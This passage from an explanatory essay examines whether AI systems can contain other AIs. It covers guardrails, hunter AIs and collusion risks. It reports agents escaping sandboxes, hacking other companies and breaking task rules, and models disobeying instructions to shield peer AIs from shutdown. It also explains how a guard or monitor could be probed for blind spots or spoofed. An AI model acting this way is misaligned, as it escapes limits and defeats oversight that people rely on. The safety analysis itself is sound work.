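Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of AIs "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind these incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Anthropic similarly considers its first three cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment.

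The details support this reading fairly well. All four of Anthropic's cases came from tests built by the same partner, with an internet connection left open by accident. The first three cases involved six runs, about one in 23,500 of those reviewed, and four of the six hit the same company. A few boxes seem to have been faulty among many sound ones, rather than every run carrying a small risk. OpenAI's agents were working without the usual safeguards. The company later found that its ordinary ChatGPT setup could make attempts to compromise its infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

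Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, sees a problem that better configuration won't fix. Agents from several developers chose methods that nobody had authorised, even though the companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing this. OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot". One of the independent investigators warned in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last one people get.

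OpenAI's case is hard to attribute to a configuration error, because the company had tested its sandbox and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. At AISI, some faulty test instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

The two readings are compatible, and the second seems more useful for judging boxes. Each mistake was avoidable, but three organisations that specialise in advanced AI made different ones within a few months. A box includes the people who configure it, and if they regularly leave gaps, a plan that depends on there being no gaps is a bad plan. The incidents strongly support the premise that boxes have flaws their builders don't know about.

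These incidents are much weaker evidence that intelligence defeats containment. Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so a less capable attacker might have managed it too. The boxes were also light, in Babcock and colleagues' terms. None had an air gap, and OpenAI had deliberately connected its sandboxes to a shared service, so heavy containment might have held.

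In some cases, the last barrier was the AI's own behaviour. One of Anthropic's models kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. A second considered that possibility but convinced itself otherwise. The third and newest concluded that the target was real and stopped. Some of OpenAI's agents also refused to join the attack. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic about its newest model, but three cases under different conditions can't establish a trend. AISI advises other testers not to make containment depend on a model choosing to respect its boundaries.

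### Low risk because of limited ability

If the boxes were this leaky, something else must explain why the damage was modest. METR considered a broader version of that question in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe from misalignment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that case on several claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent the resulting harm.

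Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

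Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In November, METR published a second review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research and drew on much more private information. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

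A model's limited ability is a good reason to consider it safe, but developers are working hard to remove that limit. Anthropic acknowledges that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow. Its overseers would then need to notice the change in time, and METR wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

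## Could a specialised AI contain other AIs?

Another machine might be able to keep up with an AI when people can't. A containing AI is an AI whose main job is to restrain, disable or remove other AIs. LeCun described one in a February 2016 Facebook post, which Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*.

LeCun used mock computer tags to mark the post as "not being really serious". He wrote that engineers could already build superhuman machines for narrow jobs, such as a $30 toy that wins at chess, but didn't know how to build a general one. If somebody built a malevolent AGI, people would only have to build a narrow AI "whose only expertise and purpose is to destroy the nasty AGI". He thought that if both had the same computing resources, the narrow AI would be much better at attacking than the AGI at defending itself, because it could devote all its resources to the fight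 while the AGI also had to take over the world.

Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumed that the tags referred to this scheme but did not comment on it. He objected to the word "malevolent", because the people he knew were worried about AIs that harm society while pursuing some other goal. Such AIs are also a problem for the scheme, because people would quickly send a destroyer after an openly hostile AI, but a misaligned one might seem helpful until it was too late.

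LeCun repeated the idea in 2019, without the tags, when Russell challenged him and Tony Zador with the coffee robot. In the last of his five replies, LeCun wrote that a second machine designed solely to neutralise an evil superintelligence "will win every time" with similar computing resources, "because specialized machines always beat general ones". The Next Web reprinted the replies in *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019). LeCun and Zador's Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, doesn't mention a machine that fights other machines.

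In 2016 he said the destroyer won mainly because it didn't have to divide its effort, but in 2019 he said it won because it was a specialist.

In the same *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Zador proposed "protector robots" whose only goal would be to stop other robots from killing people. Ideally, they would prevent the kind of fight that LeCun's machine is supposed to win. Zador presumed they would be at least as well armed as the coffee robots, so any robot that considered killing its owner would face a serious risk of retaliation.

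Russell called the suggestion "frankly terrifying". Bengio took him to mean that the protectors could also be misaligned and would have weapons. LeCun answered that such systems would resemble police rather than an army, with a "jurisdiction" limited to AIs. The comparison helps describe their purpose, but it is little evidence that they would succeed. Police officers are about as clever as the people they arrest, usually outnumber them, and don't face suspects who can copy themselves. AIs policing a superintelligent AI might not have these advantages.

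LeCun also thought the discussion premature. Until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine, he wrote, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". That was reasonable in 2019, but AI agents have since escaped their sandboxes and broken into other companies' servers.

### Forty units against a hundred

In 2016, LeCun argued that an AI built only to destroy a rogue AI would have the advantage, because it could use all its computing power for attack. A rogue AI is one that acts outside human control in ways its makers didn't intend. Suppose that the destroyer and the rogue AI each have 100 units of computing power. If the rogue AI uses 40 units for defence and 60 for its other aims, while the destroyer uses all 100 for attack, the destroyer has an advantage of 2.5 to 1.

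But the rogue AI could postpone its other aims and spend all 100 units on defence. The two sides would then be equal, and the benefit of undivided effort would be gone.

It would have good reason to do this. Suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. The rogue AI then has a 40/140 chance of survival, or 29%, if it divides its effort, and a 50% chance if it postpones everything else. An AI that wants to run the world for centuries loses very little by waiting a month. The coffee robot disabled its owner for the same reason. An AI whose goal has a deadline would lose more by waiting, which is another reason to give AIs short jobs with a clear end.

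That leaves specialisation. Suppose the destroyer's design suits the job better, so it does 1.5 times as much with each unit of computing power.

| Case | Destroyer's strength | Rogue AI's defence | Destroyer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rogue AI spends 40% on defence | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| The rogue AI spends 100% on defence | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| The destroyer is also 1.5 times as efficient | 150 | 100 | 60% |
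| The rogue AI builds an equally efficient defender | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| The destroyer also gets ten times the computing power | 1,500 | 150 | 91% |

A real contest could be much more lopsided than this rule implies. But to win "every time", as LeCun puts it, the specialised AI would seem to need a very large advantage in efficiency or resources, and an efficiency advantage is no use if the rogue AI can copy it.

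A stalemate would also help, because a rogue AI that uses all its resources to survive can't do much else. But it might survive by hiding, which could take far fewer resources than fighting.

### A lion against a shark

Results from chess strongly support LeCun's claim about specialists. *LLMs vs Chess* (Ozsvald, 2026) reports that four leading language models each lost all six games against Stockfish, a specialised chess engine, at its lowest skill level. *ChessArena* (Liu, 2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games. None beat an engine that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to a program that chooses moves at random.

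General models have since improved a lot. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, at 2,243 on the scale of the chess site Lichess, the level of a strong club player. The estimate comes from only 13 games, and the true figure could plausibly be 200 points higher or lower.

Stockfish is still far ahead. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026) lists it at 3,653 on a rating list for chess programs. The two scales don't match exactly, but if they did, Gemini would average about one point in every 3,350 games, given the gap of 1,410 points.

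Specialists don't even need equal resources. The same comparison lists a chess network from Google DeepMind at 2,895, though it has only 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and doesn't search through possible moves. Liu also trained a small general model on chess, and it approached the level of much larger ones. An efficiency advantage far above 1.5 is therefore realistic in chess.

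But the language models in these tests have to choose their own moves. Stockfish is free to download, so a model that could run other programs could use Stockfish to choose its moves. It would then play chess about as well as Stockfish and still be able to do everything else. A tournament organiser can forbid this, but nobody can enforce such a rule on an AI that has already escaped.

The Spectator's *LLM chess* compares early games between ChatGPT and Stockfish to "watching a floundering lion fight a shark". Stockfish, a specialised chess engine, wins because the contest is limited to chess. LeCun's proposed AI for destroying other AIs would have to fight its opponent outside its own speciality.

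Computer security is closer to the job of a containing AI, and the evidence there is mixed. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got past software designed specifically to isolate them, but that software wasn't an AI that could adapt to the attack. The AI agents that helped stop them at Hugging Face worked with a human security team on the company's own servers, so their success is weak evidence that a specialised AI beats a general one.

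### A narrow goal and a broad task

LeCun's destroyer has a narrow goal, but that doesn't mean narrow skills would be enough to achieve it.

A chess engine doesn't need to model money, law or psychology because its opponent can't use them on the board. A rogue AI might rent more computers, persuade someone to protect a copy of it, or rewrite itself until it no longer resembled the original. An AI built to destroy it would have to recognise and respond to each of these moves. To handle anything a general AI might do, it would need to be fairly general itself, even if it used all its skills for a single purpose.

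Some parts of containing an AI are narrow tasks. A scanner that looks for exact copies of a known program doesn't need to understand people or markets, and it might find nearly every copy of an AI that can't alter itself. Antivirus software has worked this way for decades. This method works less well against programs that change, and a capable rogue AI would have a strong reason to change itself.

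The guard's job also gets narrower when the AI has fewer ways to act. If the AI can affect the world only by submitting requests to one program, the guard has to judge only those requests. LeCun's claim is therefore much more plausible for an AI that is still in its box than for one that has escaped.

### Checking actions before they happen

A guardrail AI checks another AI's proposed actions before they take effect. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the 2019 debate, has since become the best-known advocate of this approach. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own and would estimate how likely statements are to be true.

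Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue that an AI needs three things to be dangerous in the way people fear: intelligence, goals, and the means to act on the world. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it could act only by reporting probabilities. Training it to explain a fixed set of data, with no reward for what happens after it answers, is supposed to keep it from developing goals.

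As a guardrail, Scientist AI would work out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action breaks the rule under at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability was too high. Suppose the rule is "don't damage other people's data", and an agent wants to publish a private database. A guard that used only the most literal reading would allow this, because publishing the data leaves it undamaged. Scientist AI would reject it if a broader reading, in which exposing private data counts as damage, was plausible enough.

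It would also reject requests with an impossible premise. The probability of harm given an impossible event is zero divided by zero, so any answer is as good as any other, and a clever AI might exploit that.

By 2026 the test had become more precise. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the risk of each action with the risk of doing nothing. If the probability of harm is *p* with the action and *q* without it, the guardrail calculates the excess log-odds,

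excess = log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − log[*q*/(1 − *q*)],

and withholds approval if the result is above a chosen threshold.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a serious outage without the patch. If the patch raises this to 10%, the excess is about 0.75 (using natural logarithms), and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it. If the patch lowers the chance to 4%, the excess is negative and the guardrail allows it. A cruder rule that blocked anything with more than a 1% chance of harm would block the patch in both cases, even though it makes an outage less likely in the second.

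LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio works, announced the later paper as a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper's central argument is that a faulty predictor is unlikely to let a dangerous plan through by coincidence, because it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If it had to get ten particular questions wrong, with an independent 10% chance of error on each, it would do so only once in 10 billion times. The training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so it shouldn't push predictors towards that pattern of errors.

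The argument is attractive but has large gaps. It excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and it covers only harms that need many coordinated errors. A guard unable to recognise a certain chemical as poisonous could make the same mistake every time without any hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues also set out requirements for separating facts from what people have merely claimed, a crucial step, but don't provide a finished method for doing it. Their argument supports trying to build Scientist AI, but it isn't evidence that a working version would catch a superintelligence.

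Tests of simpler guardrails have had mixed results. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examined guards that use a "world model", an AI that forecasts whether an action will lead to a risky state, which rules it would break, and why. Relying more heavily on these forecasts didn't consistently make agents safer. The most protective form of the method could help, but the benefit varied between models and settings. It could also stop agents from finishing their tasks, and it used substantially more computing power. These guards resemble the short-term version of the plan, which would adapt existing language models, though they weren't Scientist AIs themselves.

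### How clever does a guard have to be?

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues required the guardrail to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards. Otherwise, the AI might find a plan whose danger the guardrail couldn't detect. The requirement fits Engels and colleagues' estimates, in which an overseer 400 points behind lost most of the games. It also makes guardrails expensive, because each more capable agent needs a more capable guardrail.

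In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) made a more modest proposal for "AI guardians", oversight systems that would check whether other AIs had strayed from the law or their programmers' guidelines and correct those that had. They thought AIs would have to do this work because no human could follow the changes in a system that kept learning after its release.

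The proposed guardians have several jobs. A monitor would travel with a self-driving car and make sure it didn't learn to speed by copying human drivers. An interrogator would investigate a series of drone crashes, and an auditor would review an AI's advice about hospital patients. An enforcer might warn a military contractor whose computers kept getting hacked, then alert its clients if it ignored the warnings. The guardians would mostly inspect the working systems rather than confine them, because the aim was to leave those systems plenty of freedom.

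Etzioni and Etzioni say that a guardian needn't be more intelligent than the system it oversees, as long as that system can't outwit or short-circuit it. They compare the guardian to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects.

Whether a simple guard is enough depends on the rule it enforces. A circuit breaker compares one current with one limit, so it would still trip if the appliance were more intelligent. A speed monitor is nearly as simple. But no instrument measures whether a proposed law will hurt people, so a guard that has to judge this needs to understand roughly as much as the AI that proposed the law.

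*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes the distinction exact for language models that can produce any finite text. A perfect guard is possible only if some algorithm can decide which outputs break the rule. An algorithm can perfectly enforce "no more than 1,000 characters", but other rules are undecidable, as harm is in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof. A guard that blocks when in doubt, as the water-heater container did, has its own risks, such as withholding correct advice in an emergency.

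A guard can also fail if it stays the same while the other AI adapts. In the 2019 debate, LeCun compared an AI that sets another's objectives to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network produces imitations and a second tries to detect them. Bengio replied that training the imitating network against a fixed detector doesn't work. The imitating network finds one kind of output that gets past the detector and keeps producing it. An agent that learned from a guardrail's decisions could get past it in a similar way, which is a reason to keep improving the guardrail and to hide the details of its decisions from the agent.

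Even a perfect guardrail can't stop an AI that doesn't have to go through it. A hostile group could build an agent without one, or an agent could escape. Because of this, Bengio and colleagues concede that people might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a rogue one, even though they argue at length for guards without goals. They suggest using Scientist AI to find out whether anyone can build such an agent.

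### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, imagines that guardrails have failed and a rogue AI is spreading around the world and about to cause a catastrophe. He asks what the United States could do by itself and at short notice. Besides drastic measures against electronics and the internet, he considers two kinds of AI tool, which he wants to keep narrow and give little or no agency.

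The first is "digital vermin", an idea Vermeer credits to his colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto the computers the rogue AI was using and run useless calculations on them, leaving it less computing power. Vermeer compares them to an invasive pest released into an ecosystem.

The specialised AIs would need to be able to break into computers, stay there, and modify themselves well enough to compete in new environments while the rogue AI tried to remove them. Ideally they would have a kill switch so that people could get rid of them afterwards, but Vermeer treats this as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

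Digital vermin avoid much of the difficulty with LeCun's destroyer because they don't have to understand what the rogue AI is planning. They are closer to his virus, which can kill a person without being intelligent. They could even impose the handicap that LeCun took for granted in 2016. If vermin use up 60 of the rogue AI's 100 units, it has only 40 left for defence, even if it postpones everything else. But they would also slow down whatever else people were running on those computers.

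Using up resources doesn't get rid of the rogue AI. Vermeer's second tool is hunter/killer AI, which would search the systems the rogue AI had spread to and delete it. This is the closest thing to LeCun's proposal in a serious policy paper.

A hunter/killer AI would have to meet three requirements:

- It can break into computers and keep running there.
- It can disrupt, contain or remove an opponent that adapts and has considerable computing power.
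- It stays under human control or reliably shares human goals.

Vermeer expects the first to be achievable, since the rogue AI would already have shown that an AI can do it. He doubts that a hunter could meet the other two at once. Without the independence of a rogue AI, it may be too constrained to win. He considers pairing it with a guardrail AI, but the guardrail might slow it down too much. (Whether people could keep control of such a tool is a question for the next section.)

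Removal also has to be faster than copying. Suppose every copy of the rogue AI makes one new copy a day, and the hunter then deletes a fraction *h* of all the copies. Their number changes by a factor of 2(1 − *h*) each day.

| Share of copies deleted each day | What happens to 10,000 copies |
|---|---|
| 40% | They grow to about 62,000 in ten days |
| 50% | The number stays the same |
| 60% | Fewer than one remains, on average, after 42 days |
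| 90% | Fewer than one remains, on average, after 6 days |

Even if a hunter deleted 40% of all copies every day, the number of copies would still grow. The figures in the table also apply only if the hunter can reach every copy. A single backup on a disconnected disk could start the copying again.

### Whole data centres

The hunter might have a big advantage in computing power. Vermeer points out that a rogue AI would probably have to gather it from scattered devices and fight their defences, while governments could give the hunter entire data centres. He thinks this might make up for the restrictions needed to keep the hunter under control.

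This is a better argument than LeCun's, because it doesn't depend on the two sides being equal or the specialist being more efficient. In the earlier example, ten times the computing power raised the destroyer's chance from 50% to 91%, even though the rogue AI had copied its methods and put everything into defence. The argument also relies on an advantage people already have, since they own the data centres.

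However, Vermeer says this advantage depends on ability being closely tied to computing power. A rogue AI inside a large company might already control a data centre, or could rent space in one under a false name. Extra computing power would also help the hunter plan its attack more than it would help with the deletion itself, which has to happen on whatever machines the rogue AI occupies and is limited by their speed.

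### When each design acts

The proposals differ most in when they act, and that largely determines how much freedom they need.

| Design | When it acts | What it does | Freedom it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Before each action | Rejects actions that look too risky | Very little, since it only estimates probabilities |
| AI guardians | While a system is in use, or after something goes wrong | Monitor, investigate and correct | Access to the system, and sometimes the power to intervene |
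| Protector robots | When another robot threatens people | Deter or fight it | Weapons, and some discretion about using them |
| Digital vermin | After a rogue AI has spread | Use up its computing power | The ability to spread and change without supervision |
| Hunter/killer AI | After a rogue AI has spread | Finds and deletes it | Access to other people's computers, and perhaps as much independence as the rogue AI |

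A guardrail needs very little freedom because its overseers have already routed every action through it. An escaped AI's actions don't pass through the containing AI, which therefore has to find the rogue AI and break into the systems it is running on. To do this, the containing AI needs many of the abilities that made the rogue AI dangerous.

This counts in favour of guardrails, but they aren't a substitute for hunters. Somebody has to install a guardrail before anything goes wrong, and an AI company can choose not to. A hunter is meant for cases where at least one company has made that choice.

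Vermeer thinks AI tools seem more likely to work than his other options, but that they are highly speculative and bring risks of their own. He doubts that any of the options would work reliably. He would layer them, using AI tools first and then disrupting the internet to stop any remaining AI from spreading. This order makes sense because an AI that hunts other AIs needs the network too.

He also assumes that a government has to act quickly, which would be difficult with a tool that nobody has built. LeCun spoke of building the destroyer after somebody had built the dangerous AGI, but by then a government might have only days to do it. A government that wanted a hunter would have to develop and test it in advance. A realistic test would require something very like a rogue AI, and a box strong enough to hold both it and the hunter.

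## Who would control the containing AI?

People want a containing AI because a superintelligence might be too capable for them to contain. But an AI that can overpower a superintelligence may be just as hard for them to contain. They could build a third AI to contain the second, but it would probably have to be stronger still, and it would raise the same problem, as would every AI added after it.

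One of two ways out of this regress is to use a containing AI that is weaker overall than the AI it contains, and stronger only at its own job. Stockfish beats every human at chess, yet it doesn't need to be contained. An AI that was superhuman only at scanning files might be just as easy to control. This approach works best for an AI that stands guard inside a box, because one that chases an escaped AI needs a much wider range of skills.

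Alternatively, people could trust the containing AI because it has the right goals. They would then have solved alignment for at least one very capable system, and could presumably have used the same method on the AI that went rogue, unless somebody else built it. A careful developer can't align a careless rival's AI but might be able to defend people against it, though the developer would have to solve alignment for the containing AI first.

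### Strong enough or obedient enough

Vermeer thinks an AI strong enough to defeat a rogue AI may be impossible to keep under lasting human control, because every limit on the containing AI is a handicap against an opponent that has none.

Even a mild limit on a hunter AI could decide whether it contains a rogue one. If the rogue AI's copies double every day, a hunter that deletes 60% of them a day eventually eliminates them. Suppose its overseers insist on approving each computer it enters, and this makes it a third slower. It now deletes only 40% a day, and the copies multiply. The overseers would be under great pressure to stop checking just when a mistake by the hunter could do the most harm.

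Controls also give the rogue AI something to attack. Vermeer makes this point about a kill switch, but it applies to any channel people use to give the hunter orders. A rogue AI that could imitate the overseers might call off the hunt or redirect it. Closing the channel would prevent this, but would also stop the real overseers from giving orders.

A kill switch is even less reliable in programs that modify themselves, as digital vermin would. Suppose random changes break the switch in one copy in a million. If there are ten million copies, using the switch leaves about ten running, and those could make more copies that the switch can't stop.

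Vermeer counts loss of control among the risks of these tools, and warns that a hunter could become "a secondary problem". He hopes data centres would make up for the limits on the hunter, but they would also make it much more dangerous if those limits failed.

### An AI that sets another AI's goals

In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell raised an early version of the same worry when he expressed alarm at armed protector robots. Bengio then suggested that AIs might one day be clever enough to foil people's attempts to give them safe objectives. LeCun replied that people could build similarly powerful AIs to set those objectives. But somebody would still have to set the second group's objectives.

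Bengio's answer drew on actor-critic learning, in which one part of the system, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, learns to estimate how well things will turn out. He wrote that critics tend to be biased, so researchers use them to make learning less noisy and don't treat their estimates as the objective itself.

A small bias matters much more when another AI is searching for it. If a learned judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that could try 100,000 harmful plans on a copy of the judge would find about ten that passed. Retraining the judge on those ten would help only if somebody could tell they were harmful.

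LeCun also relied on people's ability to rewrite a machine's objective. That ability is useful with a guard AI running in its owner's data centre, but much less so with a hunter AI that has copied itself onto thousands of other people's computers.

Bengio also worried that a person or company that owned a very powerful AI might use it greedily, and that an AI that obeyed its owner perfectly would make this worse.

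### Godzilla against Mega-Godzilla

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made this objection in his 2022 essay "Godzilla Strategies". He compared using one AI to protect people from another to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He borrowed the image from a comic essay by James Mickens about using software to correct hardware errors.

Wentworth asks the reader to imagine being the mayor of Tokyo. The mayor's researchers have an elaborate plan for using Godzilla safely, with an answer to every problem the mayor can think of. Wentworth says the mayor should still refuse, because something nobody thought of will go wrong and the city will have one or two giant monsters in it.

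The important part of Wentworth's argument is that people couldn't recover from the mistake. They use an AI overseer because they can't spot the problems themselves, so if the overseer misses one, nobody else is likely to notice. The same is true when two AIs debate in front of a human judge, or when one AI designs its successor. Wentworth would be more hopeful if people could reliably read an AI's internal workings, but he thinks this ability would provide nearly all of the safety and the second AI would add little.

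This is a good objection to relying on one AI as the only protection against another. Several readers pointed out that it is less convincing once Mega-Godzilla is already on its way, because the mayor may then be better off with a monster than without one. Vermeer considers a hunter only for such an emergency.

Other readers objected that engineers routinely build reliable systems out of unreliable parts. For example, software corrects hardware errors by storing three copies of a number and using the majority value. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the result can be wrong only when at least two copies are corrupt, which happens about 0.03% of the time.

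Wentworth replied that he would be much more optimistic about AI overseers if people had a theory of alignment as solid as the theory behind error-correcting codes. He has a point. Those codes work because engineers know what kinds of error to expect, and because a faulty disk doesn't search for the combination of errors that would fool the other two, as a misaligned AI might.

### How much can weaker AIs do?

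People already get help from AIs that nobody is afraid of. Eli, who wrote up a discussion with Wentworth, observed that alignment researchers were using an AI whenever they searched Google. He thought it fairly likely that such AIs could account for at least half of the productivity in alignment research.

Wentworth agreed that AIs would help with the research, but doubted they would help enough. If AIs supply a share *s* of the research, the total output is 1/(1 − *s*) times what people would produce alone, so a share of 50% doubles it. Wentworth expected people either to solve alignment or to fall short by a factor of more than ten, so he thought a doubling was unlikely to make the difference.

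If AIs did 90% of the work, output would be multiplied by ten, and at 99% it would be multiplied by a hundred. Small differences in the share therefore matter a great deal near the top of the range. Eli thought 90% was less likely than not, but not crazy. The last few per cent may be the hardest work, though, and AIs that could do it might themselves be a threat.

### A chain of policemen

One of Wentworth's readers proposed starting with an ordinary Tokyo policeman instead of Godzilla. He helps create a slightly stronger policeman, whom he can still understand and trust. That one helps create the next, and so on until the last is strong enough to deal with Mega-Godzilla. If a policeman can't vouch for his successor, he warns everybody and the process stops.

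Wentworth responded that a hundred creatures, each trying to keep the next in check, would provide a hundred opportunities for something to go wrong. If each link in this chain holds with probability *q* and failures are independent, all *n* links hold with probability *q*^*n*.

| Chance that each link holds | Chance that 10 links all hold | Chance that 100 links all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
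| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Links that each seem quite safe can therefore make a very unsafe chain. Using fewer links makes each step bigger and riskier. In Engels and colleagues' model, a chain helped only if the form of oversight already favoured the overseer. The policeman's warning would help if he knew that he was out of his depth, but not if he was mistaken about that, or was misaligned and preferred to keep quiet.

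The same reader suggested using many interlinked chains, so that people could survive a broken link. With three independent chains of ten links, each link 95% reliable, at least one chain holds about 94% of the time, compared with 60% for a single chain. But people also have to know which chain to believe. If they go with the majority, and broken chains always give the same wrong answer, they are right only 65% of the time. Extra chains help much more if an honest AI can prove that the others are wrong, for example by pointing to a flaw that people can check.

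### Shared blind spots

These figures all change if the AIs have the same flaws. A single chain becomes less fragile. If all ten policemen are sound or all ten have the same fault, the chain holds 95% of the time instead of 60%. But backups become nearly useless. Three overseers with independent 5% chances of missing a danger would all miss it once in 8,000 times, compared with once in 20 if they have the same blind spot.

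Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for cases between these extremes. Suppose two AIs wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two AIs have error rates of 10% and 5%, they are both wrong 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and 5% of the time when the less accurate AI shares all of the other's errors. Knowing only how accurate each AI is therefore leaves a tenfold uncertainty about how well one can check the other.

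An obvious remedy is to use AIs from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, choosing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, that would cut shared errors from 2.9% to 2.2%. The measured benefit was small and inconsistent, with shared errors falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with that classifier but rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

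Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

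Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reported in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges also tend to favour models that resemble them. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The bias remained after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

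None of these models was trying to deceive its judge, so the results cover only unintentional mistakes. An AI that deliberately looked for shared blind spots could do more damage than one would expect from the averages.

### Would the guards collude?

AIs could also fail together on purpose. The usual argument is that several superintelligences would all do better by cooperating with each other than by policing each other for people's benefit, and would be clever enough to find a way to cooperate.

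A contest between only two AIs looks especially vulnerable to a deal between them. Suppose a hunter wants resources for itself and has a 60% chance of defeating the rogue AI, but the fight would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake. On average, the hunter would end up with 48% of the original resources and the rogue AI with 32%. If they agreed to split everything 60–40, both would gain, and people would get nothing. A hunter that cared only about deleting its opponent would have no reason to accept, which is a point in favour of giving hunters narrow goals.

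Eric Drexler, whose plan for confining superhuman machines Vinge had attacked in 1993, thinks designers can prevent collusion. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he proposes dividing large tasks among many AIs. Some compete to suggest plans, and others compete to criticise them. People choose a plan with advice from competing AIs, specialised agents carry it out in small steps, and other systems monitor the results. People don't have to trust any single AI, as long as the AIs don't all deceive them together.

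Drexler argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly. Designers can reverse these conditions by using many different systems with opposing objectives, allowing few communication channels between them, and having fixed models answer each question with no memory of earlier ones. A single honest critic could then expose collusion among the others.

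Adding critics makes a deception harder to hide, because a conspiracy needs every member to keep quiet. If each of nine critics has an independent 20% chance of exposing a deception, all nine stay silent only 13% of the time. But Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading AI judges provide only about as much independent information as two. Two independent critics would both stay silent 64% of the time. Drexler's plan therefore needs much more diversity than people get by buying models from different companies.

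Drexler's conditions also have to hold in practice. Many OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, but they had similar goals and could coordinate through a message board. Some agents refused to take part, and the attack went ahead without them. Drexler's design would not have allowed the message board, but OpenAI hadn't intended the agents to have one either.

AIs may side with each other without any plan to do so. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), researchers gave eight leading models tasks that conflicted with another AI's survival. All eight sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to protect the other AI from shutdown, although nobody had told them to protect it. They protected cooperative AIs more often, but also protected ones they recognised as uncooperative. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might be copying patterns in human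 data or have a general aversion to harming other agents.

These were artificial scenarios, and developers may be able to train the behaviour away. But shutting down other AIs is a large part of a containing AI's job, so even mild reluctance to do it would be a serious defect. That reluctance may also be hard to detect. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) concludes that monitors for collusion respond to an instruction to collude, not to an agent's decision to do it.

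Drexler's approach looks most useful for AIs that answer questions or check plans, since designers can control what those AIs see and whom they communicate with. An AI that hunts other AIs on the open internet would have to remember what it had found and coordinate its copies, so most of these protections would be lost.

### Making the hunter want to stop

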